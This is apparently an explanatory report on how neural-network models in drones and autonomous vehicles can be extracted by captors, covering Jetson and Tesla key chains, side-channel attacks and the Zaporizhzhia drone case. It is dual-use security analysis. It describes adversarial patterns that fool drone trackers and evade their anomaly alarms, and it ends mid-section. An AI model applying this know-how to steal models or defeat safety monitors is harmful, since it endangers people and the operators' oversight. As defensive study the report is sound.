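# Leakage of AI Models from Captured or Compromised Autonomous Vehicles

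## What an autonomous vehicle carries and why capture exposes it

An autonomous vehicle is a drone, ground robot, boat or car that senses its surroundings and steers itself. Many such vehicles rely on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples. A vehicle that must keep working when radio contact fails or an enemy jams it has to run those networks on an onboard computer. Anyone who obtains the vehicle also obtains that computer, and may be able to read, copy or study the networks on it.

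Armed forces worried about captured equipment long before neural networks. GAO (2008), the audit office of the US Congress, reported that American weapons were at risk of exploitation when exported, stolen, or lost or damaged in combat, and dated the Pentagon's policy of building in "anti-tamper" protection to 1999. Captured equipment can now also contain trained models. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter et al., 2025), by a team from Concurrent Technologies Corporation and the US Military Academy, warns that a deployed military model "could be captured, exposing its architecture, weights, and other design features".

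### Weights, architecture and policy

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the products together with one more stored number, and passes the total through a fixed function. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the output is

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training adjusts the w's and the b's until the network's outputs are good enough. These numbers are the network's weights, also called parameters, though some writers call only the w's weights and call the b's biases. The architecture, which the designer chooses before training, is the number, size and type of the layers and how they connect. The weights and architecture together determine what the network does, so a person who has both can run it on another computer and get the same behaviour. Inference means running a trained network on new input.

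*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a 966-gram racing drone from Delft University of Technology that won an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and then beat three human world champions. The rules forbade outside aids, so all the computing took place on board. A camera takes 90 images a second. One network marks the pixels in each image that belong to a racing gate, and conventional software combines the result with motion-sensor readings to estimate the drone's position and speed. A second network takes 24 numbers describing the drone's state and the position of the gates ahead, and returns four motor commands, 500 times a second. This second network is a policy, meaning a trained function from what a vehicle senses to what it does next. A military drone could divide the work in the same way, with a detector that picks out trucks instead of gates.

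These networks are small. The Delft policy has three layers of 64 neurons and 10,180 weights, which take up about 41 kilobytes at four bytes each. The racing drone in *On Your Own* (2025) uses a larger network to detect gates, with 3.2 million parameters, or about 13 megabytes at the same precision, and another with 1.1 million parameters to locate their corners. Any of these could be copied over an ordinary cable in seconds, so a captor who can reach the file can quickly take the whole network.

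A self-driving car has a longer chain of the same kind. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026) describes cameras, lidar, radar and heat-sensing cameras that feed detection networks, whose results go on to planning and control software. Importantly for security, it adds that the entertainment system and the program that fetches software updates often share chips with the driving software.

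### From the flash chip to the processor

The Delft drone's main computer was an NVIDIA Jetson, a small board for robots and similar devices. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, developers using TensorRT, the company's software for fast inference, convert a trained network into an "engine" before deployment. This file is tuned to one type of graphics processor and holds the network's structure and almost all of its weights. In a vehicle, it would normally be stored on a flash chip or a solid-state drive, which keeps its contents without power.

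At start-up, a runtime program reads the engine file and copies the weights into working memory, where they take up roughly as much space as the file did. During inference, the processor handles each new image one layer at a time. It fetches weights from working memory in small blocks, holds them briefly in on-chip memory, and does the layer's multiplications and additions. Some vehicles use a neural processing unit, a chip built for this arithmetic, but the weights follow much the same route.

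Security engineers call the model stored on the flash chip "data at rest" and the model in memory and in the processor "data in use". Protecting one does not protect the other. Data at rest survives a crash or a flat battery, but data in use mostly disappears when the power is lost. As long as the vehicle is running, data in use is exposed to anything that can read the memory.

An attacker with administrator rights can copy a loaded model's weights from a Jetson's memory. Desktop graphics cards usually have their own memory, but in the Tegra chips that Jetson boards use, the main processor and the built-in graphics processor share one memory, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA for Tegra*. In *Tessera*, Naskar (2026) loaded two image classifiers and a small language model on a Jetson AGX Xavier, then used a separate program with administrator rights to read the weights of all three from the shared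 memory. The copies matched the originals byte for byte, and the method exploited no software flaw. The experiment assumed administrator rights, which are hard to get on a well-configured vehicle. Encrypting the model file on the flash chip would not have prevented the copying, because the program never touched that file.

### What encryption does, and the problem of the key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, which is a number, can restore it. Keys are commonly 256 bits long, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, too many for anyone to find the right one by guessing. A captor who copies a properly encrypted model from a flash chip without the key gets only data that looks random.

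The owner now has to protect a 32-byte key instead of a model of several megabytes, but the vehicle needs the key as much as it needed the model. *If crypto keys aren't protected, they can't protect data* (Route Fifty, 2011) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, compares a key to the combination of a safe, since even the strongest safe gives no protection against someone who has the combination. The model's security therefore depends on where the key is kept.

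The key to an encrypted model on a phone or laptop can be kept elsewhere. *Amulet* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the device downloads the encrypted model and proves over the network that it is running genuine software in a protected part of its processor. The company sends the key only after that check, and can refuse a device that it believes stolen. A drone whose communications are jammed cannot request the key, so its designers have to store on board either the key or another secret that unlocks it. Naskar proposes permanently fusing a private key into the processor during manufacture and using it to unwrap the model's key at loading time. Another option is a trusted platform module (TPM), a standardised security component that stores keys and releases them only under set conditions.

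Wherever the key is stored, the software must use it to decrypt the weights before inference can start, because encrypted weights produce meaningless output. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of a model that ships with Android phones, points out that someone with privileged access to a running device can capture a model as the inference software loads it, even if the decrypted version is never written to storage. The researchers didn't need to do this for the model they studied, because they recovered it from the stored files.

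### Three adversaries

How much any of this helps an attacker depends on what the attacker can touch, and for how long.

A remote intruder doesn't have physical possession of the vehicle, but gets in through a radio, a mobile connection, a maintenance laptop or a poisoned software update, and can work only while the vehicle is switched on. With administrator rights, the intruder can do what Naskar did. An intruder with fewer rights can see less, but Aaryan and Zhou review attacks in which an ordinary program, such as one that might run a car's entertainment system, reads the chip's temperature and clock speed and infers which neural network is running. A vehicle that operates without a communications link gives a remote intruder fewer openings, at least during the mission.

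The captor of a dead or damaged vehicle has the hardware but cannot run it, and so has access only to data at rest. A high-speed crash may leave only a drone's cracked circuit board, but the flash chips on it may be intact, and a laboratory can read them separately. The captor can recover the model if the owner left it unencrypted, or if the key is stored in readable form on the same board. A captor who repairs the main board is no longer in this category, because the vehicle now works.

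A captor with a working vehicle and weeks of laboratory time is the hardest adversary to stop. A vehicle that can start by itself in the field will generally do the same on a workbench, unlocking its model each time. The captor can restart it as often as needed, feed the cameras any picture, record every motor command and take measurements throughout. This access allows two kinds of attack. Side-channel attacks use information that escapes through a chip's timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions while it computes. Fault injection disturbs the chip, for instance with a very brief drop in voltage, so that it skips or miscalculates a step, such as a password check. *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators* (Ganji, 2025) lists both among the ways an attacker could extract model weights.

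*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on two Jetson boards that indicates how much effort it takes to extract a model's weights. It assumes an attacker who knows the network's architecture and can open the device and hold a probe near the chip, but who finds no flaw in its software. The researchers recorded electromagnetic emissions for ten days on an older Jetson Nano and for one day on a newer Orin Nano. After another day or two aligning the recordings, they recovered one weight every five or six minutes, and this work can be spread over many computers. The attack is impractical at a roadside, but a state laboratory could carry it out.

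White-box access means seeing the model's weights and architecture, which also lets an attacker calculate exactly how a small change in the input will alter the output. Black-box access means the attacker can only supply inputs and observe outputs. Someone who captures a working vehicle can have something close to black-box access on the first day, and uses the laboratory work to try to gain white-box access. An attacker with only black-box access can still train an imitation of the model on its answers to a long series of queries. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) counts both this and theft of the weights as model extraction.

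### The argument in five premises

These pieces combine into an argument that a vehicle which must decrypt its own model cannot keep that model from a patient captor:

1. A vehicle that must work without a link carries its model.
2. Ordinary inference needs the weights unencrypted.
3. The vehicle must therefore be able to reach the key unaided.
4. A captor with time and equipment can obtain the key or the weights.
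5. Computing on encrypted weights is too slow to avoid this.

Conclusion: owners should plan as if a captor will have the model.

Premise 1 covers only vehicles that have to act without a connection, an ability military planners increasingly want. TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* recommends that battlefield systems use central coordination while the link holds and a clearly bounded local capability when it drops. The vehicle has to carry whatever that local capability needs. By contrast, a delivery robot that stops when it loses its signal could leave its larger models on a server.

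The word "ordinary" in premise 2 matters because some processors encrypt everything that leaves the chip, using keys fused into the hardware, so even the working memory holds only encrypted data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this "encryption in use". The chip still computes on unencrypted numbers, so the weights are exposed inside it but not in memory. A captor then has to attack the chip itself.

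Premise 3 also allows a middle option. An operator could load the key just before launch and keep it only in the vehicle's working memory, so that a crash that cuts the power usually erases it. The vehicle then cannot restart by itself after a power failure, and the key is still in memory if someone captures the vehicle while it is running.

Most of the disagreement is likely to concern premise 4, which holds if the captor can recover either the key or the weights. The evidence that a captor can recover the weights directly is weaker than the Jetson experiment might suggest. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), no earlier attack on a device of this sort had recovered every layer of a trained model of realistic depth. In the paper's own analysis, the number of measurements grew exponentially with the number of layers but hardly depended on the total number of weights, so a deep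 network may take far longer to extract than a shallow one of the same size. The key is a much smaller target, and attackers have decades of practice at extracting keys from chips. The premise also doesn't specify how much time the captor needs. The US Department of Defense's *What Is Anti Tamper* describes the aim of such protection as to "prevent and/or delay" exploitation, and a year's delay is as good as prevention for a model that its owner will replace in six months.

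Premise 5 excludes fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and get an encrypted result, so that in principle the weights would never need to appear in plain form. Ganji writes that it can protect a model's parameters during inference but requires a lot of computation. Whether it is too slow for a vehicle depends on how quickly the vehicle must react, and the Delft policy has two milliseconds to produce each set of motor commands.

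The conclusion is advice about planning, and it can be sound even if many captors fail to extract the model. An owner has to decide what to put on board before knowing who might capture the vehicle, and rarely learns what happened to it once it is lost. Some suppliers already sell on this basis. Mercury Systems' *Protecting Drones In the Event of Compromise or Capture* (2026) urges designs that start from "the inevitability of hardware capture". The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells protective electronics. The claim is also weaker than the conclusion here, since the company expects the drone to be lost but still hopes to protect what is stored inside.

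## What has been read from recovered drones and what a captor can do with a model

Russia and Ukraine regularly recover each other's drones, some of which now carry neural networks. The best documented case began on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded, killing three people.

### What investigators read in Zaporizhzhia

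In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a report for The New York Times, Kramer (2026) described how Ukrainian officers, drone experts and a forensic team examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. The drones had no antennas but contained an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Operators had programmed the drone that killed the three people to fly to a particular petrol station. The officials believe it then chose its exact target, probably propane tanks, by itself. Some of the drones Russia tested in the area failed to explode and stayed intact. Reporters photographed the modules inside two drones, and NVIDIA confirmed that the pictures showed a Jetson Orin.

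According to the officials, the module had no encryption, and they were able to read terrain images and code on it. The drone used the images to follow landmarks and stay on course. The code showed what types of target its makers had trained it to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) gives the same account and includes petrol station infrastructure among the target types.

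Neither Kramer nor Militarnyi mentions weights. A list of target categories often sits in a small file beside the model, and a person can read it without examining the network. But a detector running on this computer also needed its weights on board, and the investigators could have copied them with the other files unless the makers had encrypted only the weights file. The published accounts do not report whether the investigators did so or whether they ran the model.

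The accounts also differ on which drone the data came from. Kramer attributes it to the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack". Meduza's *NYT* (2026) also refers to the drone that struck the city, but notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* describes unencrypted modules both from the attack and from intact test drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says the computers were found in the wreckage of other Russian drones. All of these outlets drew on the same newspaper investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence. Most of that evidence comes from officials of a country at war, and NVIDIA has confirmed only the hardware.

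The case is weak evidence that a vehicle cannot keep its model from a patient captor, because the drone's makers apparently made no attempt to protect the data. It does show that an army will send an experimental targeting system over enemy territory unencrypted, even when some of the drones are likely to land intact.

### Other recovered drones

Ukrainian investigators have found the same family of computers in several other Russian weapons. Militarnyi lists the V2U attack drone, whose Chinese-made minicomputer contains a Jetson Orin, and a camera-equipped version of the Iranian Shahed-136 recovered in June 2025. An earlier example is the Lancet-3, a drone that dives into its target and uses a Jetson module to seek and track objects, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet 3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*. For *Nvidia AI Computers Keep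 Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) searched Ukraine's public database of recovered parts and found nine NVIDIA components across seven types of weapon.

The most advanced of these weapons is the S-71 Monochrome, a new cruise missile launched from aircraft. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) announced in August that specialists had identified a Jetson Orin in it, which "may indicate" that the missile uses artificial intelligence. The announcement concerns foreign parts and sanctions, and mentions no data from the module. The Insider adds that the module's markings date it to March 2025. Recovering such a computer shows that a weapon could run a neural network, but not that one was installed or that anyone managed to read it.

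Russia has been studying a Western counterpart, the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply lines far behind the front. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the Hornet can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, and most Ukrainian Hornet strikes have used its AI guidance, which the manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, developed in-house. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* reports that Russian specialists have collected and examined the remains of many Hornets. They had apparently made little progress with the software by May 2026, when Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported that Russian forces had captured and taken apart a Hornet, but without the software that makes it work.

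In December Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer of a Russian drone development centre, claimed much more. Миронов (2026), in *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*, an article for the Russian state news site Vesti, reports him saying that his engineers had opened the Hornet's "brains" and put them into a "cybernetic sleep", in which the drone flew imaginary missions and found and destroyed imaginary targets until the engineers understood how it worked. He said this gave them access to protocols and data libraries that the Ukrainian army had used.

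Kuzyakin's description resembles hardware-in-the-loop simulation, a routine engineering method. Engineers connect a real onboard computer to a simulator that supplies artificial camera images and sensor readings, and record the computer's commands. The computer must still start up, but the engineers don't need the model's decryption key. If the claim is true, it is a case of black-box access to a captured military system. "Data libraries" could mean the model's weights, but it could equally mean maps or ordinary program files. The claim comes from one engineer, who has a professional interest in it and was speaking to state media.

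Before these cases, the best-known loss of this kind was the RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone that Iran captured in December 2011. Iran displayed what it called a copy in 2014, and in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials described as modelled on it. Iran needed years to build an aircraft of similar shape, whereas copying a file of model weights takes seconds and produces an exact copy.

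### Reusing the capability

A captor who has the weights can run the model with little difficulty. Software that NVIDIA's tools have tuned for one type of graphics processor may run only on that type, but resellers widely offer Jetson modules, even to buyers in countries where NVIDIA does not sell. The captor also needs a camera much like the original, and the code that prepares camera images for the network and turns its output into steering. A captor who copies an entire unencrypted drive gets all of the software.

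Yuri Knutov, a Russian military commentator quoted in Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026), said that the hack of the Hornet would make it possible to copy American technology. This is still a prediction, and none of the reports on the Hornet or the Molniya describes either army using a model taken from the other in its own drones.

Reuse may also be less useful than Knutov expects. An army trains its detector to find the enemy's vehicles, so a captured detector will be best at finding the captor's own. To use it against the other side, the captor would have to train it further on pictures of that side's equipment. This usually takes fewer pictures and less computing than training from scratch, but a captor who already has a good detector may gain very little. The navigation software could be more valuable, because it works the same way whoever is flying.

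### Defeating the model with altered images

A leaked model also tells the captor how to fool the drones that are still flying, because small changes to an image can make a neural network badly wrong. For a network m that turns an image x into a steering angle, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, describe the attacker's problem as finding the change τ that makes

|m(x + τ) − m(x)|

as large as possible, while keeping the size of τ below a limit ε so that a person does not notice it. With white-box access the attacker can compute the gradient, which is how much the output would move if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker adjusts every pixel a little in the most damaging direction, computes the gradient again, and repeats. In one of their examples an invisible change moves the predicted steering angle from 0.1 to 21 degrees.

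Zhang and colleagues wanted a single change that would work on every image in a stretch of driving and disturb both speed and steering. They tested the method on 14 videos of city driving and three networks that steer directly from camera images. Their main result was a steering error of more than 3.5 degrees on 96.3% of images, but the average error was 29.2 degrees for one network, 25.6 for another and only 3.54 for the third. They ran the tests offline on recorded video and altered the pixels directly, which on a real road would require control of the camera feed.

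In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) applied the idea outdoors, using a printed umbrella against drones that follow a person. Such a drone runs a tracking network that draws a box around the person in each image, and the drone flies forward or back to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone's software treats the person as moving away, and the drone comes closer. The researchers therefore designed a pattern that makes the network lock on to a small patch of the umbrella instead of the whole person. In a more elaborate "progressive" version, the tracked patch keeps shrinking as the drone approaches, so the drone never settles at a new distance.

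They had full access to four trackers and designed patterns for each. They then tried the umbrellas on three consumer drones whose software they had not seen, flying each drone ten times. The percentages below are the share of trials in which the drone ended up within a given distance of the umbrella. Nine metres is the range of a net gun, and half a metre counts as a crash.

| Target | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
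|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two known trackers, progressive pattern | 6–12 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four known trackers, simpler pattern | 6–12 m | 100% | 86–100% | 0% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro, software unknown | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo, software unknown | about 2 m | n/a | n/a | 60% |
| HoverAir X1, software unknown | about 2 m | n/a | n/a | 80% |

The last column is more informative than the 100% figures for nine metres, because some of those trials started closer than nine metres. With the weights, the researchers could bring two trackers all the way in every time, though for safety a person carried the drone by hand, following the tracker's output. The consumer drones did fly, but the two that crashed were very light models that started only two metres away, and the more sophisticated DJI Mini 4 Pro never came within half a metre.

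Only one of the umbrellas fooled the consumer drones. It carried the simpler pattern, designed for a tracker called MixFormer, and happened to look like a standing person. Tests on video show that the patterns worked less often on trackers they weren't made for, which explains why the other umbrellas failed. Xie and colleagues measured how often a tracker confidently locked on to a small part of the umbrella, averaging the rate over stricter and looser definitions of success. Progressive patterns scored 53.6% on the trackers they were made for and 4.0% on others. The simpler patterns scored 33.9% and 13.1%, respectively. Progressive patterns therefore depend more on having the target's model, which a leak would provide.

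White-box access also helped the researchers evade alarms. One defence they tested, PercepGuard, raises an alarm if the tracked box does not move the way a pedestrian's would. It caught 60.7% of the ordinary attacks, but only 2.8% after the researchers designed them to include smooth, pedestrian-like motion. A second system, VOGUES, compares the tracker's output with that of an object detector and a program that estimates body posture. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4%, although an ordinary umbrella set it off 66.3% of the time. A captor who copies a vehicle's monitoring software along with its tracker could design an attack against both.

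This is less certain to work against a weapon. The umbrella performed well at up to 20 metres and might work at 30 or 40. An attack drone may detect a truck from much farther away, so a pattern on the truck's roof would have to be large and would still cover few pixels in the image. Patterns also did worse in unfamiliar settings, scoring 34.0% when both the person and the place were new. However, an army would only need the detector to miss the truck, and with a copy of the detector it could test paint schemes and netting on a computer before sending anything to the front.

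### Inferring the training data

An attacker can sometimes work backwards from a model to its training data. In a model inversion attack, the attacker starts with an artificial image and adjusts it until the model is as confident as possible that the image belongs to a certain class. The result can resemble the training images. Shumaker and colleagues worry that an enemy could learn about a military's capabilities, intentions and plans this way, and they built an automated test to measure the risk before a model goes into service.

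Their test reconstructs a batch of images for each class and computes four percentages. The first is how often a separately trained classifier assigns the reconstructions to the correct class. The next two measure how well a program that describes pictures in words can work out what each class is. The fourth is the accuracy of an imitation model trained with the help of the reconstructions. The risk score is the average of the four percentages. A score below 55 counts as low risk, and a score above 65 counts as high risk.

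One common type of network scored 69 on a public set of everyday pictures. The same type scored 40.9 when the researchers trained it to tell apart five classes of military vehicle, including tanks, self-propelled artillery and air defence systems. When they tuned the attack tools on the model's own training pictures, which a captor would not normally have, the score rose only to 46.0.

Even that figure probably overstates the leak. The first of the four percentages was 97%, but the researchers concede that it does not capture what the images look like. The other three average about 29%. The picture-describing software identified the correct class 33% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among five classes. The imitation model was right on 29% of test images, compared with 69% for the original.

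Military models may be more vulnerable to inversion than the low score suggests. Shumaker and colleagues attribute the score partly to the target's poor accuracy, and a detector accurate enough for combat might reveal more. But a captor may often not need inversion. Investigators of the Zaporizhzhia module did not have to reconstruct any terrain images, because the drone carried the originals as ordinary files.

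### Learning targets, tactics and blind spots

Ukraine learned from the code in the Molniya what Russia was trying to hit. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and at military recruitment centres. A defender who knows the targets can move or cover them. The code may also have a legal use, because a program that lists civilian objects as targets is evidence of its makers' intent, and the owner cannot erase that evidence by updating the software.

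Ukraine learned a good deal about the drones without opening any files. According to Meduza, they came in waves, and the one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. From this and the missing antennas, air defence commanders learned that jamming the control link would be useless because there was none. The terrain images could also show the areas over which Russia had prepared the drones to navigate.

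Blind spots are harder to find by examining wreckage. Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil's *'Confunde caminhões com ônibus'* (2026) reported a claim in October that the Hornet confuses trucks with buses. If this is accurate, Russian drivers could exploit the flaw, and investigators could use the information when looking into strikes on civilian buses. However, Russia could have learned this by watching where Hornets hit, and Russian officials have an interest in portraying an enemy weapon as indiscriminate.

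A captor with a working copy can search for weaknesses systematically by training an adversarial policy, a policy built only to beat one particular opponent. Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with simulated humanoid robots. They kept the victim's weights fixed and had an attacking robot play against it repeatedly, without giving the attacker access to those weights. In one game, the attacker had to stop the victim from running past. It learned to win without standing up, by moving on the ground in strange ways that made the victim stumble.

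Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues later applied the approach to KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Their attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights directly. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it was a poor player by ordinary standards. People can also use weaknesses that a program finds this way. A strong amateur learned the trick and beat such programs without a computer's help.

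Vehicles are a harder case than games because the captor needs a realistic simulator of the drone, its cameras and the landscape. The search also takes a very large number of attempts, and a captor with only one working flight computer can run one simulated mission at a time, at roughly the speed of real flight. With a copy of the model's weights, the captor can run thousands of missions at once on ordinary servers. If Kuzyakin's engineers did fly a Hornet in simulation, they can already run single missions, and the weights would let them run many in parallel.

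### Cheap, public and short-lived models

Some would argue that little of this matters, because the models in small drones are cheap, adapted from public ones, and out of date within weeks. Kuzyakin made a similar point about six weeks before he announced the hack, saying in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) that the Hornet has no "smart AI", only preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition. This could still describe a neural network, since a trained detector's weights are also normally fixed before take-off. But if he is right that the software is ordinary, Russia has little to gain from copying it.

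The objection is strongest against reuse, because an army that can download a public detector and train it on its own pictures does not need to steal one. The objection is weaker where the owner has spent heavily on its own data or software, as the Hornet's manufacturer may have done. Shumaker and colleagues note that military training data often comes at significant cost.

Relying on public models makes the owner more vulnerable to the other uses. Xie and colleagues designed their umbrella without capturing a drone. They worked from MixFormer, a public tracker, and the umbrella still fooled three commercial products. If a military detector is a lightly modified public model, an enemy can start designing camouflage before recovering a drone. With the leaked model, the enemy can then confirm which public model was used and correct the design against the real weights.

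Frequent replacement is a better defence, but its effect depends on how different the new model is. The fall from 53.6% to 4.0% in the umbrella tests suggests that changing to a different tracker would ruin most closely tailored patterns. A routine update usually keeps the architecture and most of the training data, so the new version may well share weaknesses with the old one, though Xie and colleagues did not test this. KataGo's developers trained it to resist the winning trick, but researchers then found new attacks that beat the improved versions. The update still forced the attackers to start a new search, for which they needed access to the new version.

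Information about targets and training data stays useful longer. If the owner replaces the detector, the captor still knows that the old one detected propane tanks, and can use that knowledge until the owner's plans change. Terrain images lose their value when the owner chooses new routes.

How quickly a captor works matters as much as how often the owner replaces the model. Once an attacker has the weights, analysis can be quick. The slower type of inversion attack that Shumaker and colleagues tried took between 12 and 48 hours on two old graphics processors. The time needed to get to the data varies more. Ukrainian officials described the contents of the unencrypted Molniya module to reporters within seven weeks of the July strike, and may have read it much sooner. About seven months passed between reports of a disassembled Hornet without its software and Kuzyakin's claim to have run the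 software. These delays are rough because they are based on publication dates, and the Hornet claim is unconfirmed. If the owners had replaced their models every month, the Molniya's would still have been current for a captor who worked quickly, but the Hornet's would have been long obsolete.

Replacement also does not stop the enemy from capturing more drones. An army that uses such drones daily loses some daily, so each new version soon reaches the enemy. The owner stays ahead if the captor has to repeat months of laboratory work for every version. But if that work has revealed a flaw in how every drone of the type protects its key, the captor can open the next version on the day it arrives.

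## How encrypted weights are unlocked on board, and how that chain has failed

A drone with an encrypted model has to find the key and decrypt the weights without anyone typing a password. Engineers solve this with a chain of programs and keys that begins inside the processor, where a captor cannot easily change anything. Researchers have broken such chains on several chips, including those in Tesla's driver-assistance computers.

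### Starting up without a password

When the power comes on, the processor runs a program called the boot ROM, which the chip's manufacturer builds into the silicon and can barely change afterwards. The boot ROM loads the next program from a flash chip and checks its digital signature before running it. A signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given file, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a captor alters a single byte of the file, the check fails. To prevent a captor from substituting another public key, the vehicle's maker burns a fingerprint of the right one into fuses, tiny switches in the chip that can change only once. Each program then checks the next, up to the operating system, in a sequence called secure boot.

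The vehicle's own software decrypts the weights only to run the model, but a captor's program could copy them out. Secure boot is meant to keep such a program from running.

Fuses can also hold a secret key. Software normally uses this key only to compute others, with a one-way calculation called a key derivation function (KDF):

new key = KDF(parent key, label, context)

The label gives the new key's purpose, and the context identifies something specific, such as one disk. The same inputs always produce the same key, so the vehicle can recompute its keys at every start instead of storing them. Someone who learns a derived key cannot compute the parent key from it.

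NVIDIA's *EKB* and NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption Concepts* set out the full route for the Jetson Orin, the computer that Ukrainian investigators found in Russian drones:

1. Early in start-up, the chip copies a 256-bit key from its fuses into a keyslot, a place inside the encryption hardware that software can use but not read.
2. Software in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the main operating system, derives further keys from the fuse key. It uses them to check and decrypt a small file that holds the disk key.
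3. From the disk key and the chip's identification number, this software derives a key unique to the device. From that key and the disk's own identifier, it derives a passphrase.
4. The passphrase unlocks the disk's master key, which the main operating system uses to decrypt data whenever a program reads it.
5. The inference program opens the model file, and the weights reach working memory in plain form.

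After step 4, a well-designed system signals the trusted software not to release the passphrase again until the next restart. By then the operating system has the master key, and any program with sufficient rights can read the files.

NVIDIA acknowledges that its disk encryption protects data if someone removes the storage chip, but not if an attacker takes over a running program or steals a login. The encryption therefore does not protect a model while it is in use.

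### Jetson modules ship with these protections off

NVIDIA lists secure boot, disk encryption, a trusted execution environment and a software TPM among the security features of Jetson modules, but the vehicle's maker has to set up the important ones. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the maker must generate keys, burn the fuses and install signed software. An earlier edition of *Secure Boot* adds that if the maker omits two options during installation, the software is installed unsigned and unencrypted. In the forum thread *How to set DBGEN and NIDEN signals on factory-fresh Orin AGX?*, one customer reports reading the fuses on a newly bought Orin and finding only zeros.

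Disk encryption is a separate choice. NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption* tells makers to switch it on when they install the software, and points them to a tool for replacing the sample key. In another forum thread, *Failing with custom keys for encrypting NVME on Jetson Orin Nano*, NVIDIA's support staff correctly told a customer that disk encryption works without burning any fuses. But if the module has no fuse key, the trusted software falls back on a fixed test key, which NVIDIA distributes with its development software. A thief who took only the encrypted disk would get nothing useful, but a captor with the whole module could obtain the test key and work from there to decrypt the disk.

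Makers who ship devices without secure boot cannot easily turn it on later. In *Jetson AGX Orin (R36.3)*, a customer with devices already in the field asked whether an over-the-air update could enable secure boot from the boot ROM upwards. NVIDIA's support staff, who "strongly recommend" the feature, answered that it could not and that each device needs a wired connection. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security* likewise requires makers to enable secure boot on the company's car computers during manufacturing. An army that had deployed a thousand drones without secure boot would have to recall every one to enable it.

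The module in Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, as one would expect if the drone's makers installed it as supplied. The protection needs no extra hardware, but it takes engineering time, and a mistake with the fuses can permanently ruin the module. The makers of a cheap experimental drone may well have decided against it.

Software flaws remain even when every protection is turned on. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published two in March 2026. *CVE-2026-24154* describes how someone with physical access to an Orin, Xavier or Thor module could interfere with an early stage of start-up, and possibly run their own code and read data. This stage can be the one that unlocks the disk, so the flaw may expose the passphrase, though NVD does not mention passphrases. *CVE-2026-24148* concerns an insecure default setting that could expose encrypted data on Orin and Xavier devices that share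 a machine ID. NVIDIA has fixed both flaws in later software for Orin and Xavier. But a captured drone keeps the software version it took off with, and the captor can wait for someone to publish a flaw in that version.

### How Tesla delivers and locks its weights

Tesla protects its networks much more thoroughly. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues analyzed Autopilot Hardware 4, the driver-assistance computer Tesla introduced in 2023. The board has two Tesla-designed chips. Each contains general-purpose processors for the driving software, a neural processor for inference, a small security processor and a small safety processor.

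The car downloads its weights from Tesla's servers in encrypted form. The key that decrypts them, which the researchers call the weight encryption key, arrives separately, and Tesla encrypts it so that only one particular chip can open it. The method relies on a kind of multiplication that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The chip has a secret number d and a public value D = d·G, where G is a fixed point on a curve that everybody knows. The server picks a temporary secret number r and sends R = r·G. Both sides can then compute the same secret:

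S = r·D = d·R

An eavesdropper who sees D and R cannot find S. The server derives an ordinary encryption key from S, uses it to encrypt the weight encryption key, and signs the package.

In the car, the safety processor checks the signature and decrypts the weight encryption key. It then re-encrypts that key with the chip's own key and saves the result in flash memory. From then on, the car can start without a connection. Whenever the car needs its networks, it loads the encrypted weights into secure memory reserved for the neural processor, recovers the weight encryption key with the chip's key, and decrypts the weights there. According to Kühnapfel and colleagues, the decrypted weights never leave that memory.

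A drone maker could copy this arrangement by loading the key at the base, before the drone flies out of contact. It would protect the weights better than disk encryption on a Jetson, because the main processor never handles them unencrypted. An intruder with administrator rights on that processor could not simply read them out of shared memory, as Naskar did on a Jetson. But the key that encrypts the weights passes unencrypted through the safety processor's memory, which the researchers marked as a weakness.

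### One success every six seconds

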